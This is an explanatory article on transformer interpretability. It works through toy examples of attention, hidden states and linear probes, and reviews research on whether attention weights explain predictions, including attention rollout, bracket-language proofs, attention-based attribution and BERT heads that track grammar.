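# Attention, hidden states and probing: three subjects of transformer interpretability research

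## The parts of a transformer and the three kinds of study

A transformer is a neural network that turns text into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of similar layers, and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next or fill a gap. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as now the dominant architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers specify how a transformer is trained, but nobody writes down the computation that training produces. Interpretability research tries to recover that computation, or at least to find out what information the network holds and where.

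Many studies of transformers examine the attention weights, which record how much each word draws on each other word. Others examine the hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes for each word. A third kind trains a small separate model, called a probe, to predict some property from the hidden states, and tests how well it does. All of these data come from the same computation, which a very small example can show in full.

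### One sentence through one layer

Suppose that each word in the sentence "Dogs bark" is one token, the unit of text that a model processes. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, in a table that it learned during training. The vectors in this example have two coordinates, while those in real models have hundreds or thousands. A token's hidden state is the vector that the model holds for it after a given layer, and the embedding serves as the hidden state before the first layer.

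Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward block then works on every token separately. Inside the attention block, several attention heads run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. Three of these matrices convert a hidden state into a query, a key and a value. The head compares queries with keys to decide how much information flows between two tokens, and the values are the information that flows. Suppose that one head produces these vectors:

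| Token | Hidden state | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| bark | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |

The head combines them by the formula from *Attention Is All You Need*:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per token, and $d_k$ is the number of coordinates in a key, in this case 2. The softmax function exponentiates each number in a row and divides the results by their total, so they are positive and sum to 1. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ corrects for keys with many coordinates. In earlier comparisons, unscaled dot products did worse than another form of attention when $d_k$ was large.

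The dot product of the query of "bark" with the key of "Dogs" is 2, and with the key of "bark" it is 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives 1.41 and 0. The exponentials are 4.11 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.80 for "Dogs" and 0.20 for "bark". The head averages the values with these weights: 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, −1) = (0.8, −0.2). A real head then multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, the output matrix, to bring it to the size of the hidden state, but this example leaves the result unchanged. The block adds this update to the old hidden state of "bark", which changes from (0, 1) to (0.8, 0.8). If there were more heads, the block would add their updates in the same way.

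The feed-forward block multiplies the hidden state by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that returns it to the original size. Each number after the nonlinear function is the activation of a neuron. Real blocks have thousands of neurons, but the one in this example has a single neuron, which sums the two coordinates, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0. Its activation is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. If the second matrix turns an activation of 1 into the vector (0, 0.5), the block adds (0, 0.3) to the hidden state, and "bark" leaves the layer with (0.8, 1.1).

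Leaving out layer normalisation, a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write the whole layer as

$$h'_{\ell}=h_{\ell-1}+\mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}),\qquad h_{\ell}=h'_{\ell}+\mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell})$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the hidden states after layer $\ell$ and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is another name for the feed-forward block. Both blocks only ever add. The hidden state after any layer therefore equals the embedding plus every update so far, and this running sum has a name of its own, the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and a final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since that last matrix is linear, the logit of a candidate word splits into a sum with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the embedding. Ferrando, Sarti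 and colleagues (2024) build much of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* on this decomposition.

### Encoders and decoders

Interpretability researchers have studied two families of model most, encoders and decoders, which differ in the tokens a head can draw on. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described the best-known encoder, also called BERT, in which every layer uses the context on both sides of a word. To apply it to a task such as question answering, users add one output layer and train it further. GPT-type models are decoders. They predict the next token from the tokens so far, and a head at a given position can draw only on that position and earlier ones.

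The difference shows up directly in the attention weights. The query of "Dogs" in the table matches the key of "bark" better than its own, so in an encoder "Dogs" would take 0.67 of its update from "bark" and 0.33 from itself. In a decoder "bark" has not yet appeared, and "Dogs" has to put its whole weight on itself. Written as matrices, with a row for each token that receives an update, the head gives

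$$A_{\text{encoder}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.33&0.67\\0.80&0.20\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_{\text{decoder}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.80&0.20\end{pmatrix}$$

The first token in a decoder therefore has the same hidden states whatever text follows it. Most early work was on BERT and its relatives. Researchers later turned to decoders as they became the more successful family, and Ferrando and colleagues expect most findings about decoders to remain relevant for encoders.

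### Where each kind of study takes its data

Researchers who study attention look at the matrix $A$. Every head in every layer produces one such matrix per text, usually drawn as a heatmap or as lines between words. The matrices are available without extra training and seem easy to read. In the example, "bark" draws mainly on its subject, "Dogs". But the matrix doesn't include the values. If the value of "Dogs" were (0.01, 0), a weight of 0.80 would add almost nothing to the head's output. Some later methods therefore multiply each weight by the length of the vector it applies to.

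To study hidden states, a researcher runs many sentences through the model and records each token's hidden state, which is a vector, at a chosen layer. These vectors form a cloud of points. The researcher then asks geometric questions, such as whether tokens with similar meanings lie close together, how far a token moves from one layer to the next, and whether the cloud fills the space or only a few directions of it. Nothing has to be labeled in advance, but someone still has to interpret the clusters and directions.

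To build a probe, a researcher chooses a property, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone, collects sentences with known labels, and trains a classifier to predict the label from the model's hidden states. The model's weights stay fixed during this training. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates plus a bias, $s = w\cdot h + b$, and converts $s$ into a probability with the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-s})$.

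Suppose that two positive sentences have the hidden states (4, 2) and (1, −1), and two negative ones have (2, 4) and (−1, 1). No cut-off on the first coordinate separates the two groups, because the positive sentences have 4 and 1 and the negative ones 2 and −1. The second coordinate fails in the same way. But the first coordinate minus the second is 2 for both positive sentences and −2 for both negative ones, and a probe with $w = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$ computes this difference. The researcher then tests the probe on sentences not used in training. A positive sentence at (3, 1.5) gets $s = 1.5$ and a probability of 0.82, so the probe classifies it correctly. A negative one at (2, 1.8) gets $s = 0.2$ and a probability of 0.55, so the probe wrongly classifies it as positive. The probe's accuracy is the share of sentences it classifies correctly in a large set of this kind.

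Besides its accuracy, the probe yields the vector $w$, a direction in the space of hidden states along which tone varies in this small sample. The linear representation hypothesis, which many researchers think is true, is that models represent a lot of concepts as directions of this kind. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and cite counterexamples.

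### Description and intervention

Attention maps, point clouds and probe accuracies are all descriptive evidence of what is present while the model runs normally. A high probe accuracy, for instance, shows that hidden states correlate with labels, but not whether the model uses the property. To learn what the model uses, a researcher has to perform an intervention, which means changing something inside the model, letting the rest of the computation run, and comparing the outputs. Barez and colleagues arrange the field's methods along a "correlational-to-causal spectrum", with probing towards the correlational end and the analysis of internal mechanisms at the causal end.

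Ablation is an intervention that removes a component or a direction, commonly by setting it to zero. In the toy layer, ablating the head removes its update of (0.8, −0.2), so "bark" enters the feed-forward block as (0, 1). The neuron's activation falls to 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and the layer ends at (0, 1) instead of (0.8, 1.1). The total change is (0.8, 0.1), which differs from the head's own update because the neuron's activation also depended on that update. The weight of 0.80 in the attention matrix does not reflect this second effect.

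Activation patching replaces an internal value with the corresponding value from another run. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, "Paris is in" and "Rome is in". They take the output of one feed-forward block from the Paris run and insert it at the same place in the Rome run, and the model's prediction flips from "Italy" to "France". In their notation, the effect of a component $c$ on input $x$ is

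$$\mathrm{diff}\big(f(x),\; f(x\mid \mathrm{do}(f^{c}(x)=\tilde h))\big)$$

where $f(x)$ is the normal output, $\tilde h$ is the patched value, and "do" marks a value that the researcher has set by hand. The difference is often one between the logits of two candidate words, such as "Italy" and "France".

Researchers can also follow up a probe by patching a hidden state along only one direction. Suppose we replace the component along $(1, -1)$ of the negative sentence at (2, 4) with that of the positive sentence at (1, −1). The sum of the coordinates stays at 6 and their difference goes from −2 to 2, so the patched hidden state is (4, 2). If the model then continues the text as though the sentence were positive, the direction affects its behaviour. If nothing changes, the probe has found information that the model does not use, at least at that layer and for that output.

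Interventions also have problems. Setting an activation to zero can put the network in a state that no real text would produce, and the resulting damage may be poor evidence of the component's normal role. This is one reason many researchers prefer to substitute an average over other inputs or a value from another real run. Later components can also compensate for a missing one, making it look less important than it was. An intervention provides stronger evidence than a description that a component affects an output, but researchers still have to interpret the effect.

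### The 2022 survey behind the division

The division into three kinds of study comes from *Visualizing and Explaining Language Models* (Braşoveanu and Andonie, 2022), which surveys only the visualizations researchers use to explain language models, not interpretability as a whole. Braşoveanu and Andonie searched the main computer-science publishers' libraries, preprints, GitHub, Medium and YouTube. For transformers, they excluded papers that used only ordinary bar, line or pie charts. They separated "holistic" tools, which are meant to show a whole model, from "focused" papers on a single subject. They then divided the focused papers into those on attention, hidden states, and "structural or information probing".

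Their list for attention begins with Jain and Wallace (2019) and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), who disagreed over whether attention weights can serve as explanations. It also includes Abnar and Zuidema (2020) and DeRose and colleagues (2021), who traced the flow of attention through a model, and Voita and colleagues (2019), who examined what individual heads do.

The survey's hidden-states category includes a paper by Song and colleagues (2020) on BERT's intermediate layers and a second 2019 paper by Voita and colleagues on how representations change from layer to layer. It also includes papers by Hao and colleagues (2020) on how information from different tokens interacts and by Vig and colleagues (2020) on causal mediation analysis, a form of activation patching. The last two papers also deal with attention heads.

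The probing studies are the most varied. Tenney and colleagues (2019) tested which linguistic properties a probe can recover at each layer. Dufter and Schütze (2020) and Eger and colleagues (2020) worked on several languages. Voita and Titov (2020) proposed evaluating probes by description length, in bits, instead of accuracy. Gauthier and colleagues (2020) ran tests from psycholinguistics, which compare a model's predictions on matched sentences.

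That makes fourteen papers. The list omits some well-known work that Braşoveanu and Andonie put elsewhere. A 2019 study of BERT's attention by Clark and colleagues appears among the holistic visualizations, and the structural probe of Hewitt and Manning (2019) appears only in the running text. The survey's sentence naming the three classes also mistakenly refers readers to the table of papers on recurrent networks, an older architecture, when the grouping is in the table of focused transformer papers. The reference may be left over from *Visualizing Transformers for NLP*, the shorter 2020 survey that Braşoveanu and Andonie later extended. The transformer table came first in that survey, but it had no such grouping.

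Fourteen papers, selected partly for their pictures, are a weak basis for a theory of the field, but the division into three subjects is still useful for asking whether a researcher's choice of subject affects their conclusions. In the toy layer, "bark" takes 0.80 of its update from "Dogs", its hidden state moves from (0, 1) to (0.8, 1.1), and a probe trained on that hidden state might correctly classify the verb's subject as plural. These statements are compatible because they describe the same computation, but researchers who each had only one of them could reach different accounts of how the model handles grammar. Whether this happens in practice depends on the details of actual studies, especially those that approached the same model or behaviour from different subjects.

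## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

A model might classify a film review as negative and put most of its attention weight on the word "waste". In 2019 several researchers tested whether such weights show which words led to a prediction. They disagreed about the results, partly because they meant different things by "explanation". An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what the model computed. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) notes that an explanation can have either quality without the other. Nearly anyone would find a heatmap that highlights "waste" convincing. Most of the dispute was about whether such heatmaps are also faithful.

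### Jain and Wallace's three tests

The dispute began with models that were not transformers. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied bidirectional LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and produce a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer on top gives each word a weight, and a classifier receives the weighted average of the hidden states:

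$$\hat y=\sigma(\theta\cdot h_\alpha),\qquad h_\alpha=\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the weight of word $t$, $h_t$ is its hidden state, $\theta$ holds the classifier's weights and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. The tasks were seven two-way classifications (including sentiment, news topics and diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries), question answering, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

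Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared the weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input, and with leave-one-out, the change in output after deleting the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings order alike minus the share they order oppositely. The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from −0.02 on one question-answering task to 0.49 on tweets about drug reactions. On IMDb film reviews it was about 0.44, so the two rankings agreed on roughly 72% of word pairs. The averages for attention and leave-one-out ranged from −0.01 to 0.47. But when they replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients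 rose to between 0.50 and 0.79.

In the second test, Jain and Wallace kept each text's hidden states fixed, randomly shuffled the attention weights among its words 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. For one negative film review, the median change was 0.006. Many other texts also showed small changes, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. The main exception was the records of patients whom the model classified as diabetic, where shuffling changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in those records are very strong evidence of diabetes.

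In the third test they searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but leave the prediction nearly unchanged. They measured the two differences as

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)=\tfrac12\sum_i|\hat y_{1i}-\hat y_{2i}|,\qquad \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_1\,\|\,\bar\alpha)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_2\,\|\,\bar\alpha)$$

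where $\bar\alpha$ is the average of the two sets of weights and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p_t\ln(p_t/q_t)$. The total variation distance (TVD) compares outputs, and the search allowed at most 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares weights. It is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that share no words. For many texts the search came close to 0.69. In the review above, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial ones "was", and both gave a prediction of 0.01.

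Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients and leave-one-out are not ground truth, and that a trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights. The reply to their paper started from the second point.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the experiments with altered weights. Training fits the attention layer and the classifier together, whereas Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text. They had therefore not shown that any model would compute those weights itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides one possible explanation of a prediction, so the existence of another does not refute it.

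"Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) runs four tests on six two-way classification tasks. The first test fixes all attention weights to be equal and retrains the model. On the two news tasks, this barely changed the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. Because a model that doesn't need attention can't be used to test whether attention explains its predictions, the paper drops these two datasets. It keeps the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), where the F1 score also fell only slightly, as a borderline case.

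They then trained eight models that differed only in their random seed, to find out how much the weights vary without adversarial training. On SST the weights were surprisingly stable. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot between seeds, which makes Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights for that group less impressive.

The next test transferred weights to a simpler model. This model processes each word without its context and then averages the results with weights that it receives from outside. If the LSTM's weights are arbitrary, they shouldn't help it. In fact they helped more than equal weights, and more than weights that the simple model learned for itself:

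| F1 score | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

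The adversarial weights in the last row come from the fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete adversarial model. Its loss for each text was

$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary, $b$ is the original model, and a larger $\lambda$ rewards more distant weights. Such models do exist. On IMDb one reached an average JSD of 0.405 with an F1 score of 0.906, slightly above the original model's. So Jain and Wallace were right that very different weights can accompany the same predictions, although their text-by-text search had exaggerated how easily this happens. But in three of the four datasets the adversarial weights were poor guides for the simple model. Anemia was the exception, and there the adversary's weights had stayed closer to the original ones.

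The transfer test is good evidence that trained attention weights carry information about which words matter for the task. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because weights that help a second model may not reflect how the first model produced its predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants plausible or faithful explanations, and that the adversarial models should concern anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation".

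### Removing the highly weighted items

In a third study, *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding test. They checked only whether attention weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer itself, leaving aside how those inputs relate to the original words. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and ran the classifier again. Their models sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes.

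Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output probabilities more than removing a random item. But for models that attend to whole sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class in about 84 to 90% of test documents. This is probably partly because documents repeat information. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one after another until the predicted class changed, and compared different orders of removal. Ordering by attention usually changed the class sooner than a random order, but it did much worse than ordering by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. For every model with an encoder, the gradient order changed the class sooner in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. Redundancy can't account for this difference, because both orders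 were applied to the same documents.

Attention did better when the encoder mixed less information between words. In models without any encoder, it ranked items about as well as gradients or better. This matches the rise in correlation that Jain and Wallace saw with their word-by-word encoder. A recurrent encoder can spread a word's information over many hidden states, in which case a weight on the hidden state for "waste" is not simply a weight on the word "waste".

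### Different weights with the same output

The algebra of a weighted average accounts for some of these results. Suppose an attention head draws on two tokens that have the same value vector, (1, 2), with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Its output is

$$0.9\,(1,2)+0.1\,(1,2)=(1,2)$$

Swapping the weights gives (1, 2) again, and so does any other split. The model itself can still compute unequal weights, because the two tokens may have different keys.

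This proves that an output does not determine the attention weights that produced it, and that one token can have nine times the weight of another in a heatmap without having a different effect. If we delete either token and rescale, the output stays at (1, 2). Multiplying the weights by the lengths of the value vectors would not change this ratio, since the lengths are equal. The example doesn't prove that attention is irrelevant in general, because with values of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the same swap would change the output from (0.8, 0) to (−0.8, 0). It also doesn't show how often trained models have interchangeable tokens.

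Different attention weights can give the same prediction even when no two hidden states are identical. A two-way classifier of the kind Jain and Wallace used reduces the weighted average to one number. If the hidden states of three words contribute scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give a total of 1, although they fall on different words. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and its weights have to meet only two linear conditions: they must sum to 1 and give the same total. Wiegreffe and Pinter were therefore unsurprised that a search for alternative weights succeeds. The shuffling result is more informative, because randomly reassigning the weights usually preserves the total only if most words have similar scores, which the algebra doesn't require. This result suggests that the recurrent encoder had already spread the evidence across the text.

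### Rollout and flow in a transformer

A transformer mixes information between tokens in every layer, so the problem grows with depth. The weights in layer 6 apply to hidden states that already combine many tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing attention back to the input. Both start by averaging the weights over the heads of a layer into one matrix $W$. Since each layer adds its update to the old hidden state, they mix in the identity matrix $I$, which represents the part that a token keeps:

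$$A=0.5\,W+0.5\,I$$

Suppose a two-layer encoder reads "Dogs bark", with these averaged weights and adjusted matrices (rows again stand for the receiving token):

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.6\\0.8&0.2\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.8\\0.6&0.4\end{pmatrix},\quad A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix},\quad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

Attention rollout treats each entry as the proportion of information that passes along a connection. It multiplies the proportions along each path and adds up the paths, which amounts to multiplying the matrices:

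$$A_2A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.58&0.42\\0.49&0.51\end{pmatrix}$$

Two paths lead from the final "bark" back to the input "Dogs". The one through the middle state of "Dogs" contributes 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the one through the middle state of "bark" contributes 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. The total is 0.49, which leaves 0.51 for the input "bark". The raw second-layer weight on "Dogs" was 0.60, so in this example rollout reverses which word seems more important to "bark".

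Attention flow treats the entries as capacities and computes the largest amount that could flow between two points. A path can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity connection. The two paths from the final "bark" to the input "Dogs" carry min(0.3, 0.7) = 0.3 and min(0.7, 0.4) = 0.4, or 0.7 together. The two paths to the input "bark" carry 0.3 and 0.6, or 0.9 together. These totals need not sum to 1, since the method computes each separately. In deeper networks, paths share connections, and a maximum-flow algorithm keeps the total flow through each connection within its capacity.

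Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural after openings such as "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each token in turn with an unknown-word token and measured the effect on the prediction. In the final layer, the rank correlation between these effects and raw attention was 0.29, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On a sentiment model derived from BERT, they used gradients for the comparison instead, and the corresponding correlations were only 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. The large improvement in the first model evidently doesn't occur in every model and task. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticizes Abnar and Zuidema for not testing rollout or flow against relevance labels independent of the model.

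Neither method accounts for the value vectors or the feed-forward blocks, and both assume that a token keeps exactly half of its old state. In decoders, both methods favour early tokens because all later tokens can attend to them, and Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for this first. Researchers still use rollout, sometimes with narrower claims. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies it to a regression model and treats the result as propagation through attention only, not as the exact evolution of the hidden states.

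### Balanced brackets

Wiegreffe and Pinter had asked for complete models with different attention, and a mathematical description of such models now exists for one artificial task, processing strings from a bounded Dyck language. A Dyck language consists of correctly nested brackets of several types, so "[()]" belongs to it and "([)]" does not. The bounded version limits nesting to a fixed depth. The textbook method for processing such a string uses a stack, which stores each opening bracket and removes it when its partner arrives. An attention head with an equivalent role would put its weight on the most recent unmatched opening bracket, and earlier work had found such heads.

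Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, analysed transformers with two layers, in which the first layer gives only the type and depth of each bracket. They proved that, under mild conditions, a model of this kind can predict optimally at every length only if its second layer meets a balance condition. In simplified notation, the condition is

$$(k_{\text{open}}-k_{\text{close}})\cdot(q_1-q_2)=0$$

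where $k_{\text{open}}$ and $k_{\text{close}}$ are the keys of any matching pair, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the queries of any two closing brackets. Attention weights are proportional to exponentials of these dot products. The condition therefore means that the ratio between the weights of an opening bracket and its partner is the same for every closing bracket that attends to them.

The proof relies on the fact that inserting any number of completed bracket pairs into a string does not change the correct prediction. If each pair made a nonzero net contribution to the attention layer's output, enough pairs would overwhelm the information about the brackets that are still open. The contributions of the two brackets in a pair must therefore cancel. With fixed value vectors, they can cancel for every query only if the ratio of their attention weights is constant.

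The condition does not fix the ratio. Equal weights work if the partners have opposite value vectors, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If the opening bracket gets three times the weight, the values (1, 0) and (−3, 0) also work. Uniform attention over the whole string satisfies the condition too. For a particular construction with a large feed-forward network, Wen and colleagues also proved the converse, that the model can be optimal if the condition holds. The task therefore has many solutions, most of which do not look like a stack.

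Training also produces these other solutions. Wen and colleagues trained models that predicted brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but the models' attention typically didn't follow the stack pattern. Models with more balanced attention tended to generalise better, and rewarding balance during training improved performance on longer strings.

This answers the objection that Jain and Wallace altered the weights by hand, since these are whole models that compute their own attention. The proof covers only brackets and a restricted architecture, and it concerns what we can learn from attention weights alone. Someone who also examined the value vectors of one of these models could still work out how the pairs cancel. Wen and colleagues state that their results do not contradict work that reconstructs the full computation of a particular model.

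### Learning which heads to trust

*Order in the Court* (2021) recounts a question from Bastings and Filippova (2020), who asked why researchers worry about the faithfulness of attention when other methods already measure the importance of inputs. One answer is that deleting parts of a prompt to see what changes takes many runs of the model, while a single run produces the attention weights.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, used deletions to learn how to read the weights. Their method, AT2, estimates how much each part of a prompt, called a source, influenced a generated sentence. For each head, it adds up the weights on the tokens of the source and averages them over the generated tokens. The score of a source $s$ is then

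$$\mathrm{score}(s)=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\theta_{\ell h}\,\mathrm{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $\theta_{\ell h}$ is a learned coefficient for head $h$ in layer $\ell$. Suppose one head gives two sources weights of 0.6 and 0.1, and another head gives them 0.1 and 0.8. A plain average favours the second source, with 0.45 against 0.35. If deletions show that the first head is a far better guide, coefficients of 1 and 0.1 give scores of 0.61 and 0.18 and favour the first source. It is plausible that heads differ this much, since some specialise, for instance in particular grammatical relations or in copying from the prompt.

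Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients from 2,000 examples. They ran 32 random ablations on each, masking every source with a probability of one half, and recorded how likely the model was to produce its original response after each ablation. They then fitted the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining sources tracked these probabilities. This takes about as much compute as 64,000 ordinary runs of the model, but it only has to be done once. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of a single run.

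Two tests checked AT2's scores against fresh ablations. One removed the five highest-scoring sources and measured how much less likely the response became. The other removed random sets of sources and correlated the predicted effects with the real ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, AT2 did better than gradients and better than a plain average of the heads, which was especially poor for Phi-3.5-Mini. AT2 performed about as well as methods that run many ablations for every new response. Coefficients from a general dataset worked about as well as those from the task at hand.

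So attention weights can predict the effect of removing text, once ablations have established which heads to trust. This is faithfulness in a specific sense, since ablation supplies both the training signal and the test, and we can't infer from a high score what the model did with the source. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses a simpler check of the same kind. It presents attention over the sentences of a legal case as an explanation, cites Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument in support, and tests the explanation by removing the sentences with the highest weights.

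### Shifting attention in 2026

Removing text changes the hidden states along with the attention. A more direct test is to change the attention and leave the text unchanged. Dangal and Shakya (July 2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tried this on four small decoders: GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two LLaMA-3.2 models. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation help carry context forward, so more attention to these tokens might help the model use earlier text. They added a constant to these tokens' attention scores in every head before the softmax.

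With the largest constant, mean attention to such tokens at a distance of five tokens rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the smaller LLaMA model. The paper emphasises these increases of 16 and 24%, which are relative to the small starting values and are not shares of all attention. GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA showed no significant benefit. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.82 percentage points at short distances but got worse by up to 1.53 points at longer ones. The larger LLaMA got worse by up to 5.03 points, but Dangal and Shakya ran it with only two random seeds and call that result preliminary.

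They conclude that average attention is "largely descriptive rather than prescriptive", and that these tokens contribute through what their hidden states contain. That may be true, but it is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They confirmed the shift only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results are at distances of 40 to 90 tokens. They also report the effects as changes in "degradation", their term for the decline of attention with distance, and in describing this experiment they give no separate measure of how well the model predicts text.

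A second experiment tested whether the decline of attention predicts how well a model retrieves a name from earlier in a text. Between 5 and 80 tokens, attention fell by 92% in GPT-2, 90% in the smaller LLaMA and 82% in OPT-1.3B. At 80 tokens, the right name outranked three distractors in 10%, 58.5% and 84% of trials, respectively. OPT kept more attention than LLaMA and retrieved better, as one would predict from attention, though Dangal and Shakya describe this gap as the opposite of what attention would predict. The results for OPT-1.3B alone support their view better, since its retrieval improved from 36% to 84% between 10 and 80 tokens even though attention fell. However, the spacing between the facts changed along with the distance, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention either.

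Other current studies measure attention without intervening on it. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of text inserted into a model's context, using 36 matched cases. The kind that drew the most attention had no effect on behaviour, and the only kind that had an effect ranked third in attention. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why models sometimes use a word after being told not to. At the moment of decision, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it complied, and "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. The paper cautions that attention weights are a "routing" signal and don't directly show what information the model uses. It also averages the weights over all heads, as Dangal and Shakya do. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that such averages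 can be a poor guide even when some individual heads are informative, so a few heads may still have responded differently when the model failed, even though the averages were nearly equal.

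## Grammar in BERT, sought in attention heads and in hidden-state distances

In 2019 several groups scored attention heads individually, instead of averaging them, to see whether any follow the grammar of a sentence. Others looked for the same grammar in the distances between hidden states. Much of this work was on BERT, which was trained mainly to fill in masked words, without being given any grammatical analyses.

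The usual standard of comparison is a dependency tree, which links every word except one to a single word that governs it. In "The old dogs bark loudly", the verb "bark" governs its subject "dogs" and the adverb "loudly", and "dogs" governs "The" and "old". "Bark" has no governor, so it is the root of the tree. Each link has a type, such as subject or determiner. Linguists often call the governing word the head, but "governor" avoids confusion with attention heads.

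### Attention heads as parsers

Unlike Jain and Wallace, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, wanted to know what BERT had learned. A head that follows a grammatical relation therefore counted as a finding even if the model doesn't always use it for a prediction. They treated each of the 144 heads of BERT-base, 12 in each of 12 layers, as a classifier that needs no training. For every word, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's output. They compared these outputs with annotated sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, checking both the attention from a word to its governor and the reverse.

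Some relations are easy to guess from position alone, since a determiner often stands right before its noun. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with the best fixed offset, such as "always pick the next word". These are some of their results, with heads written as layer and number:

| Relation | Best head | Accuracy (%) | Best fixed offset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
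| Direct object and verb | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary and verb | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Possessor and noun | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition and its object | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject and verb | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
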